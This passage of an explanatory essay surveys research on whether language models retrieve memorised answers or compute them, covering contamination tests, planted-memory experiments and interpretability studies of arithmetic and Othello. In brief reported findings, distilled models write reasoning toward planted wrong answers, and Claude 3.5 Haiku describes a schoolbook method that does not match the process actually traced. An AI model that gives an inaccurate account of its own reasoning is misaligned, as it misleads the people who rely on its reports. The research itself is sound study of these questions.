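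Retrieval here would still involve more than looking up a method, because the model wrote worked solutions in English, while many of the influential documents were code. Some part of the network had to connect the two, and influence scores don't show how.

### Searching the whole corpus for matching words

Influence scores take so much computation that Ruis and colleagues could calculate them for only a sample of the data. Counting words takes little enough to cover all of the training text, if the developers have published it. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, did this with Pythia, a family of open models with 13 million to 12 billion parameters, and its training set, the Pile, of about 207 billion tokens.

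Wang and colleagues paired phrases from each test question with related phrases from its correct answer and counted how often both appeared in the same document. They divided this number by the count of the question phrase to get a rough probability that the answer phrase accompanies it. They then ranked the pairs by this probability and by the probability the model gave to the answer phrase. The more similar the two rankings are, the more the model's behaviour follows the statistics of its training data, which they call distributional memorization.

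The rankings agreed most on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where the correlation rose above 0.35 (0 means no relation and 1 means identical order). Agreement with the counts there also increased with model size. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, agreement was stronger for questions that require knowledge than for those that require reasoning, and it fell as models grew. Wang and colleagues found no significant relation for translation or GSM8K. In translation, larger models did better while producing more phrase pairs that never occurred together in any training document, which is hard to explain by copying.

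The GSM8K result deserves much less weight because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of those problems. Wang and colleagues define generalization as the opposite of agreement with the counts, so a model that is wrong can appear to generalize. They also rewrote the instructions to resemble the training data more or less closely. An open model called OLMo answered 36.4% of the trivia questions with familiar instructions and 29.8% with unfamiliar ones. On GSM8K it did better with unfamiliar instructions, but it scored only 3.1% with them and 2.5% with familiar ones.

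Wang and colleagues used two search tools. What's In My Big Data? counts how often phrases occur together, and infini-gram looks up word sequences of any length. The Allen Institute for AI later built on infini-gram to make OLMoTrace, a public tool that marks passages in an OLMo model's reply that appear word for word in the model's training data. Finding a passage in the training data with these tools is enough to confirm the stored-text reading for a given answer.

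Searches of the training data are much better at showing that an answer is present than that it is absent. Ruis and colleagues found that the answers to their English factual questions often appeared in other languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, where an English word search wouldn't find them. They also cite evidence that paraphrased test questions can affect a model's scores even though word matching misses them. Templates are even harder to find, because a JavaScript function for the slope may not share any phrase with a question about the line through two particular points. Finding no match is therefore evidence against a stored answer, but hardly any evidence against a stored method.

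### When memory overrules the written reasoning

A reasoning model's answer might come from the intermediate text it has just written or directly from memory. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put these two sources in conflict in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, using multiple-choice questions that each model had originally answered correctly.

To plant a memory, they fine-tuned the model on a question paired with a wrong answer and no reasoning. To interfere with the reasoning, they added a line such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is 'B'" to the text the model had written and let it continue. Both manipulations changed some answers in every model and subject they tried. Combining the two worked best when both favoured the same wrong answer. When they favoured different ones, some answers followed the memory and others followed the added line.

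DeepSeek made R1-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, by distillation, training it on text written by its larger R1 model. When the memory and the cue pointed to different wrong answers on mathematics and logic questions, the model gave the answer from memory 38.1% of the time and the cued answer 37.8% of the time. After the researchers trained the model on such questions with reinforcement learning, these rates fell to 26.2% and 25.9%, and its ordinary accuracy rose from 72.5% to 86.9%.

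Planted memories were stronger in smaller models, in distilled models and in subjects other than mathematics and logic. Distilled models were also more likely to write an argument that led to the planted answer, as though they had worked it out. Comparing distilled models with those trained by reinforcement learning is imperfect because they came from different developers and had different starting points. Retraining R1-Llama-8B gave better evidence because the researchers changed only the training.

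They then looked for the parts of R1-Llama-8B that determined whether it gave the planted answer or the original one. They selected the 5% of its attention heads, the components through which it draws on earlier tokens, whose activity best predicted the outcome. Replacing these heads' activity with that of the same heads in the unaltered model restored the original answer 87.2% of the time, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads. Copying activity in the other direction, from the altered model to the unaltered one, produced the planted answer 89.5% of the time, compared with 2.1% for randomly chosen heads. Because these experiments changed the heads' activity directly, they are evidence that the heads affect the answer rather than merely correlate with it.

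The experiment shows that memory can override written reasoning but often doesn't. It can't show how often models ordinarily retrieve answers, because the researchers chose how strongly to plant each memory, training on the wrong answers eight times. The hint, an expert's supposed opinion, is also a weak test of reasoning. A model's answer depends on the intermediate text if it follows the hint, but ignoring the hint may be better reasoning. Wang and colleagues treat following the hint as evidence that reasoning affects the answer, and later treat resisting it as a sign of stronger reasoning. Both can be true, but then the rate at which models follow the hint has no simple interpretation.

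They also alternated reinforcement learning with a step that made the model forget memorized answers. Accuracy on mathematics and logic rose to 89.1%, and it improved slightly in other subjects. If the model had only been recalling answers, suppressing them should have made it less accurate. A defender of the stored-template reading can accept this result, because the forgetting step targeted answers and left methods alone.

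### Testing for contamination when the data are secret

When developers keep their training data secret, outsiders must look for signs of contamination in a model's behaviour. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tried several such methods on six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, using questions from MMLU.

In one study, researchers searched the web for 513 questions and found substantial matching text, along with the correct answer, for 13.8% of them. Developers could therefore have collected these questions, but the search doesn't show whether they did. The researchers also tested models on 100 other questions, both in their original wording and in versions that described key terms indirectly. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals and 54.5% on the new versions. However, GPT-4o wrote the new versions and was also one of the models tested.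 Its accuracy rose from 58.8% to 67.7% on a set of plain paraphrases, so the rewriting may have changed how difficult the questions were as well as how familiar.

One method is to hide a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. Someone who knows the subject can work out the right answer, but is unlikely to know which wrong answer the question's writer invented without having seen the question. On average, the models reproduced the exact hidden option 14.2% of the time, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B did so 21.4% of the time. Some of these matches may be lucky guesses, since if the visible options are 2, 4 and 8, the hidden one may well be 16.

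Reddy and Karmakar's headline figure, that 72.5% of questions show signs of memorization, is much less convincing. A question counts if the model can fill in one missing word, but people can complete "The capital of ___ is Paris" without having seen the sentence before. Reddy and Karmakar also compare the models with someone picking words at random, which is far too weak a baseline. Their figures for DeepSeek-R1 look wrong too. The model scored 29.2% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and never filled in a missing word exactly. A fault in how the researchers read its output seems more likely than their explanation, an unusual form of memory.

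Other methods use the probabilities a model assigns to words. A model that has memorized a passage tends to give each next word a very high probability, so its output varies less than it would for an unfamiliar passage. All of these methods test for particular questions or passages. Even if they find no sign that the model was trained on a question, it may have learned how to answer it from similar ones.

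### Models that have read nothing recent

One way around this problem is to train a model on text that cannot contain the method. Searching a corpus can't rule out every possible wording of a template, but a cutoff date nearly can, because nobody could have written about a procedure before it was invented. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, as a "vintage" language model, meaning one trained only on historical text. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, its training data consist of 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions published before the end of 1930.

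Such a model could refute the stored-template reading. For example, Huffman coding, which David Huffman published in 1952, gives symbols codes made of 0s and 1s so that messages are as short as possible on average. It joins the two rarest symbols, treats them as one, and repeats. A tester could explain the problem to talkie without mentioning the solution and ask for a procedure that works for any set of symbols. If the model found Huffman's method, it would have produced a procedure that wasn't in its training data. A defender could still say that it had blended older procedures, such as Morse code's short codes for common letters, but would have to say which stored procedures supplied the step that makes Huffman's method optimal, because Morse code doesn't contain it.

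Failure would be weaker evidence, because Talkie is small by current standards and most people given Huffman's problem would fail too. The fair comparison is with a model of the same size trained on modern text, using a problem that neither model has a stored solution for.

The measurements reported for these models address a different question, how well they predict later events and text. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* quotes talkie's developers, who measured how surprising short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. When asked about the future, talkie gave an answer that expressed doubt that there would be a second world war. These results are what one would expect from a system that extends familiar patterns, but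 also from an intelligent reader in 1930, since nobody can deduce later history from old newspapers. Poor predictions therefore do little to support the approximate retrieval view.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several of these models by the average number of bits they need to encode each byte of text, where fewer bits mean better prediction. Talkie needs 1.14 bits for text from before its cutoff and 1.61 for later text, a 41% increase. TypewriterLM, which stops at 1913, goes from 1.24 to 1.60. But Llama 3.1, a modern model with a 2023 cutoff, has a 42% increase across its own cutoff, so the size of the jump evidently doesn't depend on the model being old.

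Later text may be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to what a model knows, such as changes in style and vocabulary. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which concerns a model of classical Chinese, therefore argues for comparing any rise in difficulty with a control model's. Its test material comes from long annals, arranged by year, that historians compiled after the cutoff. The annals cover events on both sides of the cutoff in much the same style. *Lüshi-1840* also cites an argument that prompting or fine-tuning a modern model doesn't remove its knowledge of later periods, which is why developers train models like this one from scratch.

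Even then, some later knowledge gets in. AI Beat's *talkie 1930 vintage llm* (2026) reports that talkie has some knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the Second World War. In a test of whether a model can invent a procedure, a single misdated textbook could spoil the result. A convincing success would therefore require a search of the training text for the procedure, including reworded and translated versions, and influence scores showing that the answer didn't depend on any document containing it.

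## Algorithms found inside trained models

Test scores and training documents are indirect evidence about how a model arrives at an answer. Researchers can also examine the computation itself, which matters most for small problems. There are only 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers below 100, so a model with billions of parameters could store every sum, and the counting argument doesn't apply. Correct answers to these problems can't show whether the model looks sums up or calculates them.

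### How researchers find a circuit and check it

A transformer processes text in layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and simple units called neurons transform it. The numbers these components produce for a particular prompt are the model's activations. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Reverse-engineering a circuit means finding the components that matter for a task and working out what each does.

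Many studies start with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some piece of information from a network's activations. Suppose a probe can read the sum of two numbers from activations in the middle of the network. The network may have computed the sum there, or the activations may contain only the two numbers, which the probe has learned to add. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the network might also hold the information without using it. To rule this out, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

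A common method is activation patching. Suppose a model answers 42 to "12 + 30 =" and 45 to "15 + 30 =". Researchers record the activations from the first prompt, run the model on the second, and overwrite one activation with its recorded value. If the answer moves towards 42, the model uses that activation to carry information about the first number. Researchers also use ablation, which means blanking out components. If the model still works after they blank out everything outside the proposed circuit, the circuit is enough to do the task.

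### Grokking and modular addition

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 10 + 3 makes 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues used a clock with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary label, so nothing in its input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

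The network soon got every training pair right but still did badly on the test pairs, as it would if it had memorized its examples. The researchers kept training it, and its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed jump is an example of grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues first reported in 2022.

When Nanda and colleagues examined the trained network, they found that its activations rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. The network places each number a at the angle wa on a circle and represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k determines how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The network then adds the two angles using identities from school trigonometry:

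cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Take adding 10 and 3 on an ordinary clock as an example. With 12 positions and k = 1, each step is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The cosine and sine are 0.5 and −0.87 for 10, and 0 and 1 for 3. The identities give 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 for the cosine of the sum and −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for its sine. These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, the position of 1. The correct answer, 1, gets a score of 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 get 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, gets −1.

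With 113 positions, a single circle with k = 1 would give the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which barely separates them. The network instead uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. They replaced the activations of 433 of its 512 neurons with values calculated from trigonometric formulas, and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, while removing all the other frequencies improved it, reducing its loss by 70%. The network therefore uses the trigonometric procedure to compute its answers.

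The stored-text reading is false for this network, because the network correctly answers almost 9,000 pairs that were not in its training data. The result also comes close to satisfying Kambhampati, since anyone can check all 12,769 pairs and measure exactly how reliable the procedure is. He could fairly object that addition modulo 113 is a very small domain.

The researchers also tracked the circuit during training. For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorized the training pairs. Over the next 8,000, it built the trigonometric circuit, but its score on the test pairs stayed flat. The test score jumped only in the next period, when the network lost the memorized solution. A tester who looked only at the network's answers during the middle period would have concluded that it was just memorizing.

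### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda and colleagues' procedure became known as the Clock algorithm after Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a slightly different network solves the same task in another way. They trained two networks on a clock with 59 positions. The one with ordinary attention learned the Clock algorithm, and the one that always gave both numbers equal weight learned what they call the Pizza algorithm.

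The Pizza algorithm also places the two numbers on a circle, but it then takes the point halfway between them. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3, 11 + 2 and 9 + 4 all make 1, and their midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line closest to the midpoint, as though the circle were cut into slices. The method fails when the numbers are opposite each other. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 both fall at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%.

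The Clock and Pizza algorithms produce different output scores, so the researchers could tell which one a network used. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the second network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. Modest changes to a network's width or attention strength could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks ran several imperfect copies in parallel.

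*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 34 that leaves 2 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 7 is 17. Groups of neurons in these networks respond to evenly spaced numbers, which narrows down the answer in a similar way.

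Whether two networks have the same template therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. A related problem arises with multiplication, which *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) treats with the same mathematics. On a clock with seven positions, the numbers from 1 to 6 can be listed in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, with places counted from 0. The number 2 is in place 2 and 6 is in place 3. Adding the places gives place 5, which holds the number 5, and 2 × 6 = 12 is also 5 on this clock, so multiplication is addition with the numbers renamed. Someone who claims that a network fetched a stored template has to say whether these are one template or two, and examining the network's internals doesn't answer that question.

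### Chollet's reply

Chollet called grokking "memorization plus regularization" when Patel offered it as evidence that networks progress from memorizing to generalizing. He argued that a network can start with a table linking every input to its output and keep pruning it until the mapping is simple enough to generalize. He cited the minimum description length principle, which holds that the shortest program that fits the data will generalize best.

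Nanda and colleagues' results support the second half of Chollet's phrase. Their networks never grokked without some form of regularization, such as weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters. But the idea of pruning a table fits less well, because the trigonometric circuit formed while the memorized solution was still in place. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats the two as separate, competing circuits. It argues that the general circuit takes longer to learn but produces equally confident answers with smaller parameters, so weight decay eventually favours it. Chollet's phrase describes the pressure on the network during training, but not the change from a memorized solution to a general circuit.

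This objection does not refute Chollet's larger claim. The finished circuit is a fixed procedure that the network applies to new numbers, which is what he means by a template. He also told Patel that gradient descent needs a dense sample of the possible inputs, whereas a search over programs can find a general rule from one or two examples. Nanda and colleagues' network needed 30% of all possible pairs, which fits his description of gradient descent. The network learned its procedure during training and could not have created a new one while answering.

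Evidence against Chollet's view would therefore have to show a model assembling a program during a single run, for a task that its training data did not cover. He told Patel that such a program could be made from "bits and pieces of existing programs", so a model could meet his definition of reasoning by combining stored parts itself. Patel suggested that the middle layers of a transformer might already be doing this. "Possibly. Why not?" Chollet answered, before returning to the models' failure on ARC. He didn't rule out this mechanism, so evidence of it would bear directly on his view.

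### How language models add

Nanda and colleagues trained their network only on modular addition, so the result doesn't establish that a model trained on general text learns anything similar. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three such models with 6 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98%.

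The researchers found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Together these form a kind of helix. The circle of period 10 gives the last digit, and the circle of period 2 gives whether the number is odd or even. To add 36 and 59 on the circle of period 10, a model can turn 216 degrees for the 6 and 324 for the 9. The total of 540 degrees is one and a half turns, which ends at the position of 5. On the circle of period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their sum of 342 degrees is the position of 95.

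Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the helix by patching in activations calculated from their helix formula instead of the models' own. At the most effective layer, patching in GPT-J's real activation raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34. Patching in the helix activation raised it by 7.21, and a standard statistical summary of the activations with the same number of values raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. In GPT-J, attention heads carry the helices for the two numbers being added to the last token, neurons in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

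This is good evidence about how the models represent numbers, but weaker evidence about how they add them. The researchers could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and they only conjecture that it uses the trigonometric identities. The helix also did worse than the statistical summary on division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it probably doesn't capture everything in how the models represent numbers. GPT-J gets a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, which it would not do if it rotated precisely.

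Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and reached a different conclusion. They traced arithmetic in the 8-billion-parameter Llama to about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of its later layers. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, or when the result leaves a particular remainder after division by a given number. Each neuron raises the scores of many answers, but together they can single one out. For 226 − 68, for instance, a neuron for results between 150 and 165 and another for results ending in 8 would leave only 158.

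Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fit that type's pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell by less. Disabling the neurons that matched a particular problem reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of others. On average, more heuristics applied to the problems the model got wrong, but they contributed less to the correct answer, so a shortage of heuristics doesn't explain the errors. In Pythia, whose developers published copies saved during training, the heuristics emerged gradually, and the researchers found no sign that they replaced an earlier mechanism.

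The two studies disagree partly about terminology. A neuron that favours results ending in 8 responds to something like the circle of period 10, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe many neurons in GPT-J with waves of the same four periods. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such periodic features exist but consider them only part of the mechanism. They also sorted neurons into categories they had defined themselves, so a coherent algorithm spread over many neurons could have looked like a collection of separate rules.

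These models don't look up two-digit sums in a table, although they have room for one. This is the clearest case against the stored-text reading, because testing behaviour alone could not have established it. Nikankin and colleagues place the mechanism between an algorithm and memorization, which is close to Chollet's remark that a smooth curve can only approximate an exact rule. The error rates also support Kambhampati, since a collection of approximate rules can't guarantee correct answers. However, both studies used numbers that the models read as single tokens, and a model that reads one digit at a time may add quite differently.

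Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, seems to store some small facts about addition and combine them in a general way. The evidence comes from a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Circuit Tracing* in March 2025. The method replaces a model's neurons with a more interpretable substitute, trained to imitate them, and traces which parts affect which on a given prompt. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applies the method to Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the answer is near 92, while another determines from the 6 and the 9 that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. The path for the last digit behaves like a small memorized table, but the same components were also active in quite different texts where the model had to add numbers that were not written as a sum.

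When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got its answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The blog post *How a LLM thinks* notes that this doesn't match the process they traced. A model's explanation of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence for or against retrieval.

### What a model puts together in a single run

An induction head is the simplest known circuit that works on material found only in the prompt. If a text mentions "Mr Zelbrich" and later reaches "Mr Zel", an induction head finds the earlier "Zel" and raises the probability of what followed it, "brich". To make this possible, an attention head in an earlier layer marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head uses these marks to find the right place to copy from. Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that these heads are the main source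 of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. They had strong causal evidence for this in small attention-only models, but mostly correlations in larger ones.

An induction head works on names that nobody has ever written before, so it can't be retrieving them from training. But it always follows the same procedure, finding the last occurrence of the current token and copying what came next, which makes it a very good example of what Chollet calls a template.

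Haiku takes an intermediate step when it completes the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The researchers found components that represent Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention, between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When they replaced the Texas components with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut and the two-step route at once. The intervention shows that the answer isn't just a stored sentence. But each step retrieves a fact, and people often write about cities, states and capitals. On Chollet's definition this would be a very small program made from two pieces, and he could reply that the way of joining them was familiar too.

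The poetry result is more surprising. The researchers gave Haiku a line ending in "grab it" and had it write a rhyming second line. Components for words such as "rabbit" were active before Haiku began that line, which then ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the components for "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. A model that produces one token at a time can therefore prepare for a word several tokens ahead, which is evidence against the claim that next-token prediction rules out even this limited kind of planning. The result is less of a problem for Chollet, because rhyming couplets are common and planning the rhyme could be part of a stored procedure for writing them.

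Haiku also uses some of the same components whatever language the prompt is in, and it does so more than a smaller, less capable model. A template that works in several languages doesn't depend on particular words. This weakens the renaming experiments' assumption that unfamiliar words stop a model from retrieving what it has stored.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, came closer to the kind of evidence that would count against Chollet's view. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model short sequences of arbitrary tokens that followed a rule. In "dax wug dax, fep lorp fep, zib mon", for example, the third item in each group repeats the first, so the next word should be "zib". If the rule were that the third item repeats the second, the answer would be "mon". The model has to work out the rule from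 the examples and apply it to words it has never seen together.

"Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models" describes three groups of attention heads. Heads in early layers convert each word into something like a variable, which represents the word's role in the pattern rather than the word itself. Heads in the middle layers then work like induction heads, but on variables, to predict which role comes next. Later heads find the word that fills that role. Patching activations between prompts with different rules changed the model's answers as this account predicts. Critics have long argued that neural networks lack variables of this kind, and some versions of the retrieval view assume the same.

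Here the model infers the rule at run time and binds it to words from the prompt. But repeating an earlier item is one of the most common patterns in text, and the three groups of heads that detect such patterns could themselves be a very general template. The result would be much stronger if the model could not have seen the rule in training.

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues reported a different kind of structure in Anthropic's models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They built a tool, the Jacobian lens, that measures how much each activation influences what a model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, says it picks out the concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it goes on to write them. Gurnee and colleagues argue that these concepts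 form a shared space, similar to the global workspace that some neuroscientists think underlies conscious thought in people. On this view, the model can report the contents of this space and reason deliberately with them, while most of its processing stays outside it.

A workspace would matter here because a model that assembles a new procedure needs somewhere to keep intermediate results that different components can use. But having one doesn't show that the model assembles new procedures, since a pocket calculator also holds intermediate results and runs only the procedures its makers gave it. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) places the reported workspace in a band of the model's middle layers, roughly where Patel guessed that models put programs together. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, wrote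 the commentary while exchanging questions with one of the researchers, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response. The commentary is expert opinion, not an independent replication.

None of these studies combines an unfamiliar task with a traced procedure. An experiment could do so by choosing ten simple operations on a list of numbers, such as reversing it, doubling each number or dropping the smallest, and chaining six of them at random. There are a million such chains, so a tester can choose one that almost certainly appears in no training text. The tester then gives the model a few example inputs and outputs without describing the rule. If the model answers new inputs correctly, researchers can look for a component that performs each operation and check whether the components run in the order the rule requires. Replacing one operation with another inside the model should change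 its answer to match the altered chain. If the examples follow a rule with the same operations in a different order, the same components should run in that order.

That result would meet Chollet's own definition of program synthesis. He could still say that the model had retrieved a general template for building programs from examples, but building programs from examples is the ability he says language models lack.

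Failing to find such a procedure would be much weaker evidence than finding one. Anthropic's researchers estimated that their method satisfactorily explained the model's behavior on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those were mostly short and simple. A model could implement a procedure in a way that no current tool would detect.

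## Internal representations of boards, maps and other world states

Many texts, such as lists of chess moves or directions through a city, describe a situation that changes as the text goes on. A network might predict such a text from memorized sequences, or it might keep an internal record of the situation and its rules, which researchers call a world model. If a network keeps an accurate record of a situation that its training data never contained, it can't have retrieved that record from memory.

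### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares played, such as F5, D6, C3. To know which moves are legal, a reader has to work out the board from the whole list.

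Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The training data represented each of the 60 playable squares as an arbitrary token and did not include the rules or specify which squares are neighbours. On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A copy trained on a much smaller set of championship games predicted an illegal move 5.17% of the time.

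To test whether the network had memorized games, the researchers trained another copy on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on the test games was 0.02%, which is strong evidence against the stored-text reading. The four openings are rotations or reflections of one another, so a network that had worked out the layout of the board could reuse what it had learned from the other three, while one that had only memorized sequences of labels could not. The result is still compatible with the stored-template reading, which allows a general procedure to be applied to new inputs.

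### What a probe can and can't show

Li and his co-authors then trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of the squares wrong. A probe with an extra layer got only 1.7% wrong at its best. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network.

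Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello and work out the board from a record of the moves, just as a probe can learn to add. The comparison with the untrained network partly answers this worry, because that network's random parameters also preserve some information about the moves, and the probe could not work out the board from it. But a trained network might store the moves in a form that is easier for a probe to use.

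Charles Jin at MIT faced the same difficulty with a model trained on short programs that steer a simulated robot. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how he changed the meanings of the instructions to see whether the probe could adapt. It didn't, which suggests that the model was tracking the robot's position and direction and that the probe wasn't working them out itself.

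Li and colleagues tested whether the Othello network uses its internal record of the board by editing that record. They adjusted the network's activations until the probe decoded a board with one square changed, let the network finish its computation, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. For example, if C2 holds a black disc, D2 holds a white one, and E2 is empty, Black can play E2 because that traps D2. If D2 were changed to black, that line would no longer make E2 legal.

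Over 1,000 such edits, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both missed legal moves and predicted illegal ones, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, the researchers used boards that no legal game can reach, and the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The training data can't have contained those positions, so the network was working out the legal moves from the board in its activations.

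This result is evidence against the view that a next-token predictor can learn only which words tend to follow which. It is much weaker evidence against Chollet's view. He would call a procedure for updating an Othello board and finding legal moves a template, because it has slots for the position and works for any game.

### One board, many local rules

The earlier linear probe failed because it was trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network instead represents whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A linear probe for these categories classified about 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for one trained on black and white. A probe's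 failure may therefore mean only that researchers guessed wrongly how the network represents the world.

A weighted sum can't work out the rules of Othello, so this result is stronger evidence than the earlier probe gave that the network had computed the board. It also made editing simpler. Adding a single vector to the activations changed a disc's owner, with an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves, and adding a different vector erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors.

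Nanda and colleagues also found evidence that the network's internal board doesn't fully explain its predictions. From about the middle of a game, the network sometimes represented the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the internal board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network apparently uses both the board and some shortcuts.

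The network has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it can't compute the board in a single run by replaying the game one move at a time. In 2024, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* proposed that it instead uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One such rule might be that the disc on B2 was probably just flipped if someone just played A1 and C3 is occupied. This rule would sometimes be wrong, and other rules would have to correct it. The finding was interim, and the analysis could not rule out that the network also uses a single compact algorithm.

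The finding resembles what Nikankin and his co-authors reported about arithmetic, and it is good evidence for something like the stored-template reading, with hundreds of tiny templates instead of one large one. But rules of this kind can combine to represent accurately a position that nobody has played before, so the finding doesn't show that the network lacks a representation of the board. One commenter on the analysis suggested that such a collection of rules may be close to the best possible method for a network of this design. If so, the collection reflects the network's limited depth and not a general inability of neural networks to find rules.

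Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways. In chess, Shubham Toshniwal and others found in 2021 that a model trained on lists of moves learned to predict legal ones, but they didn't examine its internal representations. In 2024, Adam Karvonen examined those of a model trained on games between people and found that they included the state of the board. The model also estimated the players' skill, which helps predict a person's next move but isn't given in the list of moves. Editing these representations changed the model's moves, as it had in Othello.

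### A street map of Manhattan

A model can sometimes predict legal moves without keeping track of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a version of Connect 4 in which players keep dropping discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

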